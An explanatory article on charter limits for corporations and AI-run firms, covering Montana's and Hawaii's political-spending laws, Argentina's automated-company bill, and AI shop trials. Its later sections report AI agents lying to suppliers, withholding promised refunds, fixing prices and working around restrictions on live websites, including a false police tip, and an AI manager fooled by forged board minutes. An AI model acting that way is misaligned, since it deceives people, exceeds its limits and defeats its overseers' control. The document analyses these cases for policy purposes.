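Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, devised the theory behind the new measure. In *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports Moore's argument that a state creating a corporation starts from nothing and decides which powers to give it. If the state never grants the power to spend on elections, there is no power for the law to restrict. "It's not regulation; it's redefinition," Moore said. On this view, the 1912 law failed because it banned corporations from using a power they had, while the new measure takes that power away.

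The theory has support in the Dartmouth College case, where Chief Justice Marshall wrote that a corporation, as "the mere creature of law", has only the properties its charter gives it. Montana has also reserved the power to alter corporate charters, so an existing company cannot easily claim that the state promised to leave the company's powers alone.

Bradley Smith, a law professor who once chaired the Federal Election Commission, replies that a state can set rules for corporations but cannot make them give up constitutional rights in exchange for incorporation. Lawyers call this the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. A state that could refuse a benefit altogether may still be barred from offering it only to people who give up a right. In 1958, for example, the Supreme Court ruled against California for requiring veterans to sign a loyalty oath to get a property tax exemption. Justice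 Anthony Kennedy applied this principle to corporations in *Citizens United*, writing that a state cannot require them to forfeit First Amendment rights in exchange for the special advantages it gives them.

Moore answers that no court has held that a state must give corporations the power to spend on politics. *Citizens United* differs from Montana's measure because it concerned an act of Congress, which had not chartered the companies it restricted. But the 2012 case concerned a state's own law and came out the same way. When the Court struck down a Massachusetts ban on corporate spending on ballot questions in 1978, Justice William Rehnquist made a version of Moore's argument in dissent. He wrote that a state could withhold political expression from the business corporations it created, and no other justice joined his opinion.

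Supporters can also point out that people in a company can still give through a political committee. But the federal law at issue in *Citizens United* also allowed corporations to set up such committees, and the majority did not think this made up for the ban.

The theory is also hard to limit to election spending. If withholding a power never restricts a right, a state could charter newspaper companies without the power to criticise the governor. The Constitution would then not require Initiative 194's exemption for news, and legislators could remove it. Supporters need to explain why the Constitution would protect a company's editorials but not its election advertisements.

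The measure's wording makes this harder. Unlike New York's 1811 act, Initiative 194 lets companies pursue any lawful purpose. It removes only a power that the Supreme Court has treated as protected speech, so a judge could easily see it as a speech ban. Under current precedent the challengers have the stronger case, although the justices were narrowly divided on the underlying question in 2010 and 2012.

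### How it reached the ballot

Jeff Mangan, a former state commissioner of political practices, founded the Transparent Election Initiative to promote the plan. His group first proposed a constitutional amendment closer to an old-fashioned charter. According to the Montana Supreme Court's *Opinion and Order* (2026), the amendment would have revoked all the powers of artificial persons and granted back only those needed for their ordinary purposes.

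Attorney General Austin Knudsen found the proposal legally defective, and in January 2026 the court agreed. Montana's constitution requires a separate vote on each amendment, and the judges found that the proposal made at least two changes. They reasoned that a voter might want to keep corporations out of elections without limiting anything else corporations do, the Missoula Current reported. In April the Montana Supreme Court (2026) held that Knudsen had been wrong to reject a revised amendment. But voters in November decided on an ordinary statute, which the legislature can change more easily than an amendment. Campaigners had collected nearly 20,000 more signatures than they needed, Common Dreams reported.

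The campaign focused on "dark money", political spending by groups that do not disclose their donors. A donor can give to a nonprofit that passes the money to a political committee, which then reports only the nonprofit's name. Steve Bullock, a Democratic former governor who had defended the 1912 ban as attorney general, endorsed the initiative.

The opposing campaign, Montanans for Free Speech, objected that the measure would silence local businesses and nonprofits while leaving billionaires free to spend without limit. In a statement published by Ballotpedia, it said that 300 billionaires had spent more than $3 billion on elections in 2024. Moore concedes that Elon Musk could still write a large cheque for a Montana election, but says Musk could no longer hide the money behind another organisation. If he is right, the measure may do more to reveal who pays for campaigns than to reduce what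 they spend.

About 65% of voters supported the initiative and 34% opposed it. Donald Trump had won Montana by about 20 percentage points two years earlier, so many Republicans almost certainly voted for it, although their state party had challenged it in court. A proposal to limit corporate powers can win a statewide vote by a wide margin, even in a conservative state.

The result is much weaker evidence of support for limits on what companies own or how long they last. In an opinion piece, Mangan called a ban on corporate election spending "the whole measure". Voters never got to decide on the original plan to revoke every power and grant some back.

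### The lawsuit

Opponents filed a federal lawsuit at 11:15 p.m. on election night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result, according to the Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026). The plaintiffs are the Frontier Institute, the Frontier Action Fund, the Montana Family Institute, the Montana Family Foundation and the state Republican Party's central committee. Winger's *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative* (2026) notes that the party is not a corporation. It sued because corporations contribute to the account it uses for independent spending on candidates.

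The plaintiffs in *Frontier Institute v. Knudsen* allege that the measure violates the freedoms of speech, assembly, petition and association, and that its vague terms leave organisations unsure what they may do. They want the court to block the law. The case is before Judge William Mercer, whom Trump appointed.

Knudsen is a defendant, but on 16 November he announced that he would not defend the measure because he believes it infringes free speech (O'Neil, 2026, *Knudsen won’t defend I-194’s constitutionality*). Four days later, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban* (O’Brien, 2026) reported that Mangan's group had asked to defend it instead. Even if the law survives, its enforcement will depend largely on an attorney general who considers it unconstitutional, so Montana's voters cannot count on him to enforce it as persistently as David Watson pursued Standard Oil in Ohio.

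The courts could uphold part of the measure and strike down the rest. *Citizens United* did not protect contributions to candidates, so the ban on those is more likely to survive than the ban on independent advertising. Federal campaign law generally overrides state rules for federal elections, so the measure might not apply to races for Congress. Judges may also have to decide whether Montana can define the powers of a company chartered in Delaware, or only those of its own corporations.

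A court ruling against the measure on free speech grounds would not settle whether a state may limit a company's capital or duration, because those limits do not single out speech. If courts upheld the measure in full, other states would have a strong precedent for withdrawing a power from both local and foreign corporations.

### Hawaii and Colorado

Hawaii passed a similar law first, through its legislature. Governor Josh Green signed Act 11 on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It withholds the power to spend on candidates and ballot measures from corporations, partnerships and nonprofits, including those from other states. It also exempts news and editorials.

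Two federal lawsuits challenge the Hawaii law. The Grassroot Institute of Hawaii, a think tank, sued in June, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a national business group, sued in September. Wing (2026), who writes for a group that supports the law, reports in *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* that Judge Leslie Kobayashi heard arguments in the first case on 13 October. She cancelled a November hearing in the second and will decide from the written arguments whether to temporarily block the law. She had not ruled in either case by 13 November.

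Opposition to Act 11 extends beyond business groups. The national American Civil Liberties Union sided with the challengers, and one member announced his resignation over this in Silvert (2026), *The ACLU Didn’t Need To Join This Fight*. But the watchdog group CREW filed a brief supporting the state. CREW argues in *The problems Citizens United created support Hawaii’s innovative solution* that the safeguards the Supreme Court expected to check corporate spending have failed. That is an argument for reconsidering *Citizens United*, which only the Supreme Court can do.

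Hawaii may also lose its current defender, Attorney General Anne Lopez. Green decided not to reappoint her, and her term ends on 7 December. Fukumoto (2026), in *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, urged state senators to ask Green's nominee, Matthew Dvonch, where he stands on the law.

Campaigners in Colorado submitted a proposal in March 2026 that uses much of Montana's wording. The text, which appears in the Colorado General Assembly's *Limits on Political Spending by Artificial Persons* (2026), would make a company that broke the rule pay the state treasury an amount equal to its illegal spending. Moore says leaders from dozens of other states have shown interest in similar measures. Federal appeals from both Montana and Hawaii go to the Ninth Circuit, so that court could rule on both laws before most of those states have to decide whether to copy them.

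## AI-run firms: laws, bills and trials

Company law already lets people leave most business decisions to software, but it usually requires a human somewhere in the structure. The directors of a Delaware corporation must be human beings, and a British company needs at least one human director. An American limited liability company (LLC) requires less structure. Its owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. It needs no board, and its members can be other companies. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that an LLC may not need any humans.

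### A company with no members

Bayern described the method in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and developed it in later articles. It has four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to act as a particular program decides.
3. She includes a clause under which the company continues even if it has no members.
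4. She gives the company some money and withdraws.

The company now has no owners, but the agreement still requires it to follow the program. The program is not a legal person and does not need to be, because the company owns the assets and makes the contracts.

The third step is the most doubtful. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern concludes that a founder can override this rule, because it is not on the act's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change. If a court disagreed, the founder could set up two LLCs and make each the sole member of the other, so that each had a member without a human being one.

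Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), doubts that courts would accept this reading, because legislators never meant to allow permanently ownerless companies. The 90 days are probably meant to give a dead member's heirs time to find a successor. The model act also defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so a judge could hold that it lapses when the last member leaves. Bayern replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that courts would not refuse to apply a statute merely because the result was unfamiliar. The act also binds the company itself to the agreement, which supports his position.

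No court appears to have ruled on a company deliberately left without members. A founder could get much the same result without the legal risk by remaining a member and never intervening. Under the model act, that member could ask a court to dissolve the LLC if its business were unlawful, but a memberless company would have no one to make the request. The state could dissolve a memberless company for unpaid fees or missing reports, but a competent program would pay and file on time.

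### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's reading of the law and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he predicted that companies controlled only by software would do best in crime, because that is where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. The police cannot arrest a program, and fear of prison does not deter it. A registered company would also give the program an identity, which would hide from the people it dealt with that no human was involved.

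LoPucki thought governments would struggle to respond, partly because American states do not know who controls the companies they charter. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States. LoPucki also expected charter competition to defeat any ban, since a company could move its registration to a state or country without one.

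The prediction about crime is open to question. A criminal program could hold cryptocurrency without registering a company, and registration would give the courts assets to seize and an address for legal papers. American banks must also identify an individual who controls a company before opening its account, although a founder could name a figurehead. LoPucki's point about moving is stronger, because the sugar and oil trusts escaped their home states' rulings that way.

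### Companies governed by code

Several states have passed laws for decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO's rules run as programs on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, and its members usually vote with digital tokens. Most DAOs are groups of people who use software to make joint decisions, and the software need not involve AI.

Members of a DAO with no legal form risk being liable for its debts, as partners in an unincorporated business are. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* describes a 2023 ruling by a federal judge in California that a DAO could count as a general partnership. A hacker had stolen about $55 million from users of a lending service called bZx, and the judge let the victims pursue claims against people who held the DAO's tokens.

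Vermont created a form of LLC for blockchain businesses in 2018. In 2021 Wyoming passed a law for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) that let founders choose whether members or a program would manage the company. The law allowed management by program only if the software could be updated, and it dissolved any DAO that took no action for a year. Tennessee passed a similar law in 2022 and Utah in 2023. In 2024 Wyoming added a nonprofit form for groups of at least 100 members. These laws settle who owes the debts when members govern through code. None was written for a company without members, so they add little to Bayern's argument.

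### Laws against AI personhood

Other laws deny AI legal personhood. Idaho passed one in 2022 that also applies to animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood.

These laws probably would not stop Bayern's founder. She does not ask the state to recognise her program as a person, because the LLC is already a legal person. A court might treat the ban on AI personhood as evidence that legislators would dislike the arrangement, but its wording does not forbid a company from following a program's instructions.

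Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, addresses this gap. It would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager, and it would make human owners or users responsible for harm the systems cause. The bill might not stop a human manager from approving whatever the software proposed. It lapses if it has not become law by the end of 2026. Legislators in Missouri have proposed a similar measure.

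### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government wants to encourage AI-run firms. The newspaper El Cronista reports that current Argentine law requires a company to have persons, who must be humans or legal entities represented by humans. On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 company law, according to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*.

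The executive's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) would let any type of company become an "automated company" if it does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no human workers for its ordinary operation. The company must declare this in its articles and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. Like other companies under the bill, it can combine unrelated purposes, and if its founders state no purpose, it can do anything lawful. It must state how long it will last, but the term can renew automatically. The bill would bar public registries from adding their own restrictions.

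The automated company still needs at least one person, human or corporate, who agrees to contribute capital. Its administrators, who do the work of directors, can also be humans or legal entities, but a legal entity must appoint one human to do the job. The administrators can let an AI system make decisions, but they remain responsible for configuring it and supervising its results.

Suppose an automated delivery company has $50,000 of assets and its system causes $500,000 of damage. The victims can claim the $50,000. To recover more, they would have to prove that an administrator was at fault, perhaps for failing to supervise the system, or persuade a court to hold the owners liable for misusing the company. Otherwise limited liability protects the owners. The bill also protects administrators who make informed business decisions in good faith. Proving fault could be hard when no employee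 saw what happened. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026), a legal news bulletin, identified intention, responsibility and proof as the plan's most delicate legal problems.

### Argentina's decentralised companies

The same bill creates a separate type of company for DAOs. A protocol, a set of technical and governance rules, can wholly or partly run such a company. The company must have at least one human representative, who acts for it whenever the law requires a person. The representative is liable only for causing deliberate harm, abusing their powers, or violating the law, the company's articles or their instructions.

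The DAO must identify every member, and it dissolves if it removes the means of identifying them or permanently loses access to its protocol. Inspectors need a court order to examine parts of the protocol that are trade secrets. A DAO cannot be the administrator of another company, so founders cannot use one to avoid naming a human.

A "promoter" signs the founding document and has unlimited liability for the costs of setting up the DAO. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this promoter as a human with unlimited liability, and its subheading refers to a human "on the hook for its debts". The draft provides much less protection than that suggests, because it calls the promoter only a "person", which could include a company, and the liability covers only formation debts and ends when the DAO registers. Stanciuc also reports that a company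 could have no shareholders, but the draft defines a company as one or more persons who agree to contribute to it.

### The case for and against

Milei promoted the plan in the *Financial Times* in early June under the name "non-human corporations". RealClearWorld's *Milei's AI Gamble* (2026) reports that he compared it to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, which he credited with inventing the limited liability corporation. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams* quotes him calling limited liability "a precondition for their existence". The AI systems would use their own judgment in unpredictable settings, and investors might well refuse to fund them if held personally liable for every mistake.

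The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper on 8 June. La Nación (2026) quotes him as saying that AI agents would make a company's decisions on hiring, investment, lawsuits and donations, and that legal personality would be an all-purpose key to financial, economic and political systems. PYMNTS reported that a critic on social media called the plan "programmed impunity" because people would take the gains and shift responsibility onto machines.

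Milei replied that a legal framework would make such companies easier to regulate, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*. Ybarra's (2026) *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* reports that Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister who designed the bill, told senators on 24 June that there was no reason to expect these companies to be less safe.

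Harari's title referred to giving AI agents legal personhood, which the bill does not do. But his objection still applies, because an automated company could also donate or sue on an AI agent's decision. Milei is right that a registered company with a named administrator is easier to find than an anonymous program. This supports requiring registration, but a state could do that without also limiting the owners' liability.

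Twelve witnesses addressed the Senate's General Legislation Committee on 11 August. According to Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*, the company lawyer Ricardo Nissen agreed that the old law needed replacing but said this bill served only to free businesspeople from liability. The head of the financial intelligence unit, which combats money laundering, said the bill kept and strengthened the existing safeguards. Sebastián Heredia Querro, a lawyer and technology entrepreneur, warned that founders were leaving because the laws of Delaware and Silicon Valley were closer to commercial life, and that more would leave unless Argentina adopted similar rules.

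New York's governor made this argument for General Electric's charter in 1892. It may be true of Argentina's old company law in general, but it gives little support to the clauses on automation. Many founders choose Delaware because American investors know its law, and a new type of Argentine company would not change that.

### The August changes and a rival bill

The bill had stalled before the August hearings, and Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, described the governing party as reviving it. The government soon made a concession. On 20 August, El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, had announced that automated companies would need a responsible person. She spoke of "physical" persons, meaning humans, but also said that the administration should include at least one legal entity competent to control the automated systems.

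El Día concluded that the change ruled out a company with no human participation. The May draft had already required an administrator and, if that administrator was itself a company, a human to act for it. The new part seems to be the competence requirement, and its value will depend on wording the government had not yet published. If the rule is loosely drafted, a shell company with no staff or money could satisfy it.

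A rival bill in the Cámara de Diputados, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would also recognise automated companies and DAOs and give them limited liability, but on stricter conditions.

| | Government's May draft | Rival bill |
|---|---|---|
| Human in an automated company | An administrator, or the human whom a corporate administrator appoints | A compliance officer living in Argentina |
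| What that person answers for | Harm caused by their own fault | The system's lawful operation, and duties to tax authorities, workers and consumers |
| If the post is empty | A substitute or the members fill it | After 30 days, administrators and members who allowed the vacancy owe the debts that arise during it |
| Insurance for harm by AI | No special requirement | Compulsory above a level of size or risk set by regulation |
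| Records of AI decisions | No special requirement | Authorities must be able to reconstruct important decisions |
| Human in a DAO | A legal representative | A contact person living in Argentina |
| DAO with unidentified owners | The registry can refuse or cancel registration | Those who governed it or profited from it owe its debts without limit |

The rival bill's insurance rule would help the delivery company's victims the most, if the company were large or risky enough to have to carry insurance. A compliance officer with modest savings could not pay the missing $450,000. The vacancy rule, like Montana's penalty, removes limited liability, which gives creditors a reason to look for breaches, but it applies only to people who allowed the vacancy.

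The committee resumed its hearings in the third week of August, as La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reported. On 20 August the government's bill was still in committee, with further debate planned before any vote.

### Project Vend

The best-known trials of AI managers began with Project Vend, in which the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in business, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a snack shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, looked for suppliers, set prices and answered customers on the office messaging system. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler without telling the model.

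Claudius started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. It ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. Customers persuaded it to give them discount codes, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It told some buyers to send money to an account that did not exist. Around 1 April it claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business.

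In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models did much better. The project expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. Anthropic gave Claudius better tools for tracking costs and customers, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also added a second AI system as chief executive, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Procedures seem to have helped more than having one AI system supervise another.

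The managers still missed legal limits until people pointed them out. They were ready to agree on a price for a future delivery of onions until an employee mentioned that a 1958 federal law bans trading in onion futures. After reports of shoplifting, Claudius offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

### A forged charter

The *Wall Street Journal* tried a version of the shop in its newsroom in late 2025. Journalists set out to manipulate Claudius and persuaded it to cut its prices to zero. It also gave away a games console, bought a live fish, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

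Andon Labs then added the AI chief executive, which stopped the giveaways for a while. A reporter responded with a forged document that described the shop as a Delaware public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's staff. She also produced false minutes in which a board suspended the chief executive's powers. After some discussion, the two AI systems accepted the documents, and everything became free again.

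The AI managers here followed what they took to be their charter, but anyone could give them a new one. A human manager would probably have called a director or looked the company up in Delaware's register. The AI managers' weakness is partly one of design, since designers could give an AI manager access to the register and require it to check.

### Larger trials

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business in which models try to make as much money as possible over a year. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had earned more than any earlier model. In the process, the model promised refunds it did not pay, lied to suppliers and agreed with competitors to fix prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it may have recognised that the business was simulated. Even so, the result suggests that an AI manager given a profit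 target may break laws its owners have not mentioned.

In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease and a budget of about $100,000. Luna chose the goods, interviewed applicants by telephone and hired staff. Andon Labs was the staff's legal employer and guaranteed their pay.

The company also opened a café in Stockholm managed by an AI agent called Mona, which used Google's Gemini model. Human baristas made the coffee. The Associated Press reported that the café took in about $5,700 in its first weeks and had spent most of its budget of about $21,000, much of it on one-off opening costs. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins and thousands of gloves for the very small café, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

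The early losses are weak evidence of what AI managers can do now, because current models are far more capable than the one that ran the first shop. The trials are more useful as a record of human help. People signed the leases, carried the goods, employed the staff and covered the losses. The trials tested AI management but not the ownerless firm that Bayern described, because none involved a company without an owner that had to find its own money or answer a lawsuit.

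### Working around restrictions

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, gives more direct evidence than shopkeeping errors do about whether an AI manager would keep to a written limit that blocked its goal. Anthropic found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

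Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one of the incidents, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam and later criticised a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it, according to *Fortune*.

These cases do not show how often Claude breaks a limit, because Anthropic was looking for unintended actions and would not have included the many tasks in which the model stopped as it should. Most of the restrictions were also obstacles in a computer system, and a model might treat a clear prohibition from its owner differently. But an AI manager would often encounter a company's purpose clause or spending limit as another obstacle to finishing a task, and Anthropic's own staff, who had full access to the model's records, did not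 always notice immediately when it got around a restriction.

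## Charter limits applied to AI-run firms

Nobody yet knows how an AI-run firm would behave under a capital cap or a fixed term, because the trials so far tested only whether AI systems could manage a small business. The case for such limits rests on predictions about an automated economy and on what happened to ordinary corporations. Scholars writing about AI-run firms mostly discuss who should be held responsible for harm the firms cause. They say much less about size, so most arguments about caps are inferences.

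### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system tries to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures have depended on people taking part in them, which has given institutions a reason to serve human interests. That reason weakens if machines become better and cheaper than people at almost every job. For example, a government funded by income tax loses money when its citizens are ill or badly educated, which would not happen if it were funded by taxes from data centres.

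*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar accounts, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stopped while firms still needed people for important work, workers would probably keep much of their influence.

Another objection is that people can lose their wages without losing all their income. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the 2025 paper, argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. The notes therefore forecast that power will end up with a small group of people. They rate everyone being disempowered, in a world where AI systems do what people intend, as about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems that don't do what people intend.

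Defenders of the original argument reply that ownership can become a formality. British officials collect customs duties in the King's name, but he has very little say in how the government spends them. Critics answer that kings lost that power through civil war and the threat of revolution rather than gradually.

### Obedient AI and fast-growing owners

Even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants, power could still pass to the owners whose firms grow fastest. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explains why automation would make this more likely. At present, extra machines are worth less and less unless there are more workers to use them, so when the rich accumulate capital, their returns tend to fall and wages tend to rise. If robots can do all the work, this correction stops. Capital's share of income, historically 20% to 40% in rich countries, would approach 100%.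 Without redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to those who started out richest, saved the most and invested for long-run growth.

Differences in growth compound quickly. If the owner of an AI-run firm with $10 million reinvests every dollar and the firm grows 50% a year, it will have about $33 billion after twenty years. If another owner starts with the same amount but employs some people and gives away part of the profit, and the firm grows 30% a year, it will have about $1.9 billion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that AI systems that do not prioritise gaining power will probably lose influence to those that do, and that this could be dangerous even if the systems are aligned with human wishes.

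No real firm is likely to grow 50% a year for two decades, since it would run short of customers, electricity or land. Inequality also need not last forever. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power is not by itself permanent disempowerment, and that anyone predicting that outcome must explain why the usual ways of correcting concentrated power would fail. Charter limits could be one of those corrections, but they would probably have to be in place before the largest owners could block them.

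### Purpose clauses

A purpose clause restricts which markets a firm can enter. A company run by people usually has to hire experts before entering a new market. A general-purpose AI system that manages deliveries might also be able to sell insurance or trade bonds, so its firm could expand at little cost. The clause would therefore rule out more opportunities for this firm than it did for firms in 1811, and the firm would have more reason to ignore it.

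Two recent proposals include similar limits. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe a "Chartered Autonomous Entity", an AI system that could own property, make contracts and exist indefinitely, but would have a duty to keep to its mandate. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, would have AI systems run companies, each tied to a purpose, under a human-controlled holding company. Both proposals aim to make AI systems accountable rather than to limit the size of firms.

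An inspector would have to check compliance from the firm's contracts and payments, because the AI system itself can do almost anything. These records can be ambiguous. For example, a delivery firm that gives restaurants six months to pay is also lending them money. If the charter barred lending, the firm's owner could set up a separate lending company run by a copy of the same system. Founders could also write a charter clause that permits every kind of business, as English lawyers did after the *Ashbury* case.

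To close these gaps, a registry could accept only purposes from a fixed list and make a firm give up any profit from other activities. Contracts outside the firm's stated purposes should remain valid, so that suppliers do not bear the loss when the firm breaches its charter. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a form of company that would fit this approach, the "A-corp", which identified humans would own and AI systems would run. Each of its legal acts would carry a digital certificate identifying the company. The company could not escape a contract by arguing that one of its AI systems had acted *ultra vires*.

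Such a certificate could also list the company's permitted activities, although Arbel and colleagues do not suggest this. A supplier's software could then check the list before agreeing to a sale.

Purpose clauses would do little to limit the size of AI-run firms even if they were perfectly enforced, because a delivery company can become enormous without entering any other business. They are better suited to keeping firms out of particular fields, such as weapons or political lobbying, but an ordinary law could do that for every firm, whatever its charter allowed.

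### Caps on capital

A capital cap acts on size directly. Take the owner who starts with $10 million and grows 50% a year, and suppose all the growth comes from reinvested profits. If the law caps a company's capital at $100 million, the firm reaches the cap after *t* years, where:

10 × 1.5^*t* = 100, so *t* = ln 10 / ln 1.5 ≈ 5.7

What happens next depends on whether the cap applies to each company or to all the companies under one person's control.

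| Year | Owner's capital with no cap | Companies needed if the cap applies to each one | Capital the owner controls if the cap covers all her companies | Profits paid out to her by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $76 million | 1 | $76 million | None |
| 10 | $577 million | 6 | $100 million | About $0.2 billion |
| 15 | $4.4 billion | 44 | $100 million | About $0.5 billion |
| 20 | $33 billion | 333 | $100 million | About $0.7 billion |

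A cap on each company would hardly affect her. In the twentieth year she would have to register about 111 new companies, or one every three days, and an AI system could file the papers. Nineteenth-century owners needed New Jersey's holding companies to combine capped firms, but she would own each new company from the start.

A cap on common control would limit the companies she controls to $100 million. They would still earn $50 million a year, which they would have to pay out. If she put that money into companies that other people control, and they also grew 50% a year, she would still have about $33 billion after twenty years. The cap limits how much business one person directs, but not necessarily how rich that person becomes. Lawmakers mainly worried about power might accept this, but those worried about inequality would also need a tax.

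The cap would also depend on how the law defines control. If control began at 30% of the votes, four friends could each own a quarter of all 333 companies, and none of them would count as controlling any. The law would have to combine the votes of people who act together and cover contracts that give one person the final say. Officials would need to know who owns each company, which American states mostly do not. The A-corp proposal would help by requiring owners to disclose their identities and making a change of ownership take effect only once it is publicly recorded.

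Ownership records also may not show that the same AI system runs many companies. Suppose 300 unrelated shopkeepers hire one AI service to manage their small businesses, and it sets all their prices. Counting the companies as a single group would punish owners who had merely bought the same software, but counting them separately could leave a very large business outside the cap. A reasonable compromise would be to count companies together only if the system shares information between them or pursues a common goal.

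### Caps on computing power

Capital can be a poor measure of what an AI-run firm can do. A firm with $5 million of its own could rent chips worth $200 million, and a firm with $100 million of its own could borrow another $900 million. To limit borrowing, the charter of the first Bank of the United States capped debts as well as capital. A modern cap would need to cover debts and rented equipment too.

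Lawmakers could instead cap the computing power a firm uses. Arbel and colleagues point out that an AI system needs computing power to run, whatever its goals. Large amounts of computing also require chips and electricity, which are harder to hide than an entry in a company's accounts, and cloud providers already bill customers for use.

A fixed computing cap would become looser as software improved. If the work done by a given chip doubled every year, a firm could do 32 times as much under the same cap after five years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and firms would dispute each reduction. The cap would also apply equally to a firm searching for new medicines and one writing spam. It might work best as a trigger for closer inspection, with a separate limit on capital.

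### Fixed terms and renewal

A fixed term would end an AI-run firm on a set date without a lawsuit, as one ended the first Bank of the United States. Leibo and colleagues suggest a modern version, a "Temporary Autonomous Entity" that would have no right to exist indefinitely and would have to delete itself under conditions set in advance.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes enforcing similar limits automatically. An AI agent would need a digital credential to do business, and every system covered by the scheme would reject the agent once its credential expired. Agents whose ownership was unclear could not register at all. A firm therefore could not keep trading within the scheme just because officials were too slow to sue it.

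The usual twenty-year term of early bank charters would be much too long for a firm growing 50% a year. Such a firm would be over 3,300 times its original size at its first review, compared with less than eight times after five years. But a five-year term for every entity registered in Delaware would mean more than 1,800 renewals every working day. Officials would either approve nearly all of them automatically, which would make the limit meaningless, or review only the largest firms.

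Owners could avoid a charter's expiry by moving the business into a new company, as the second Bank of the United States did when it continued under a Pennsylvania charter. An AI-run firm could do this more easily because its manager can be copied. Leibo and colleagues compare a penalised AI agent that clones itself under a new identity to a "phoenix company", which people set up to escape an old company's debts. They suggest that regulators could put new agents from a penalised operator on probation. An equivalent rule for fixed-term charters would treat a new company as the old one if it took over most of the old company's assets, customers or records.

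Such a rule would make expiry more serious. Lenders would hesitate to make a ten-year loan to a firm with three years left on its charter. An owner who expected renewal to be refused would stop maintaining equipment and take out as much cash as possible. Deciding on renewal early would reduce these problems but give the firm more time to lobby.

### A required human officer

A rule requiring a human officer limits how far owners can hand decisions over to machines. It is easy to check that the register names an officer, but much harder to check that the officer understands the business. An owner could appoint a relative with no savings, or one person could serve all 333 companies in the example. That person, working 2,000 hours a year, would have six hours a year for each company.

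A stronger rule would limit how many posts one person can hold, require the officer to be able to stop the AI system, and make the officer personally liable for failing to use that power. In Brensing's plan, the human-controlled holding company has a veto and can shut the AI system down. Brensing considers the objection that this only shifts responsibility, since the people behind the holding company might still escape liability. He answers that victims would at least have one company to sue, and that courts can hold owners liable if they use a company to avoid their legal duties. But courts would have to decide the owners' liability case by case, and a victim might wait years for a ruling.

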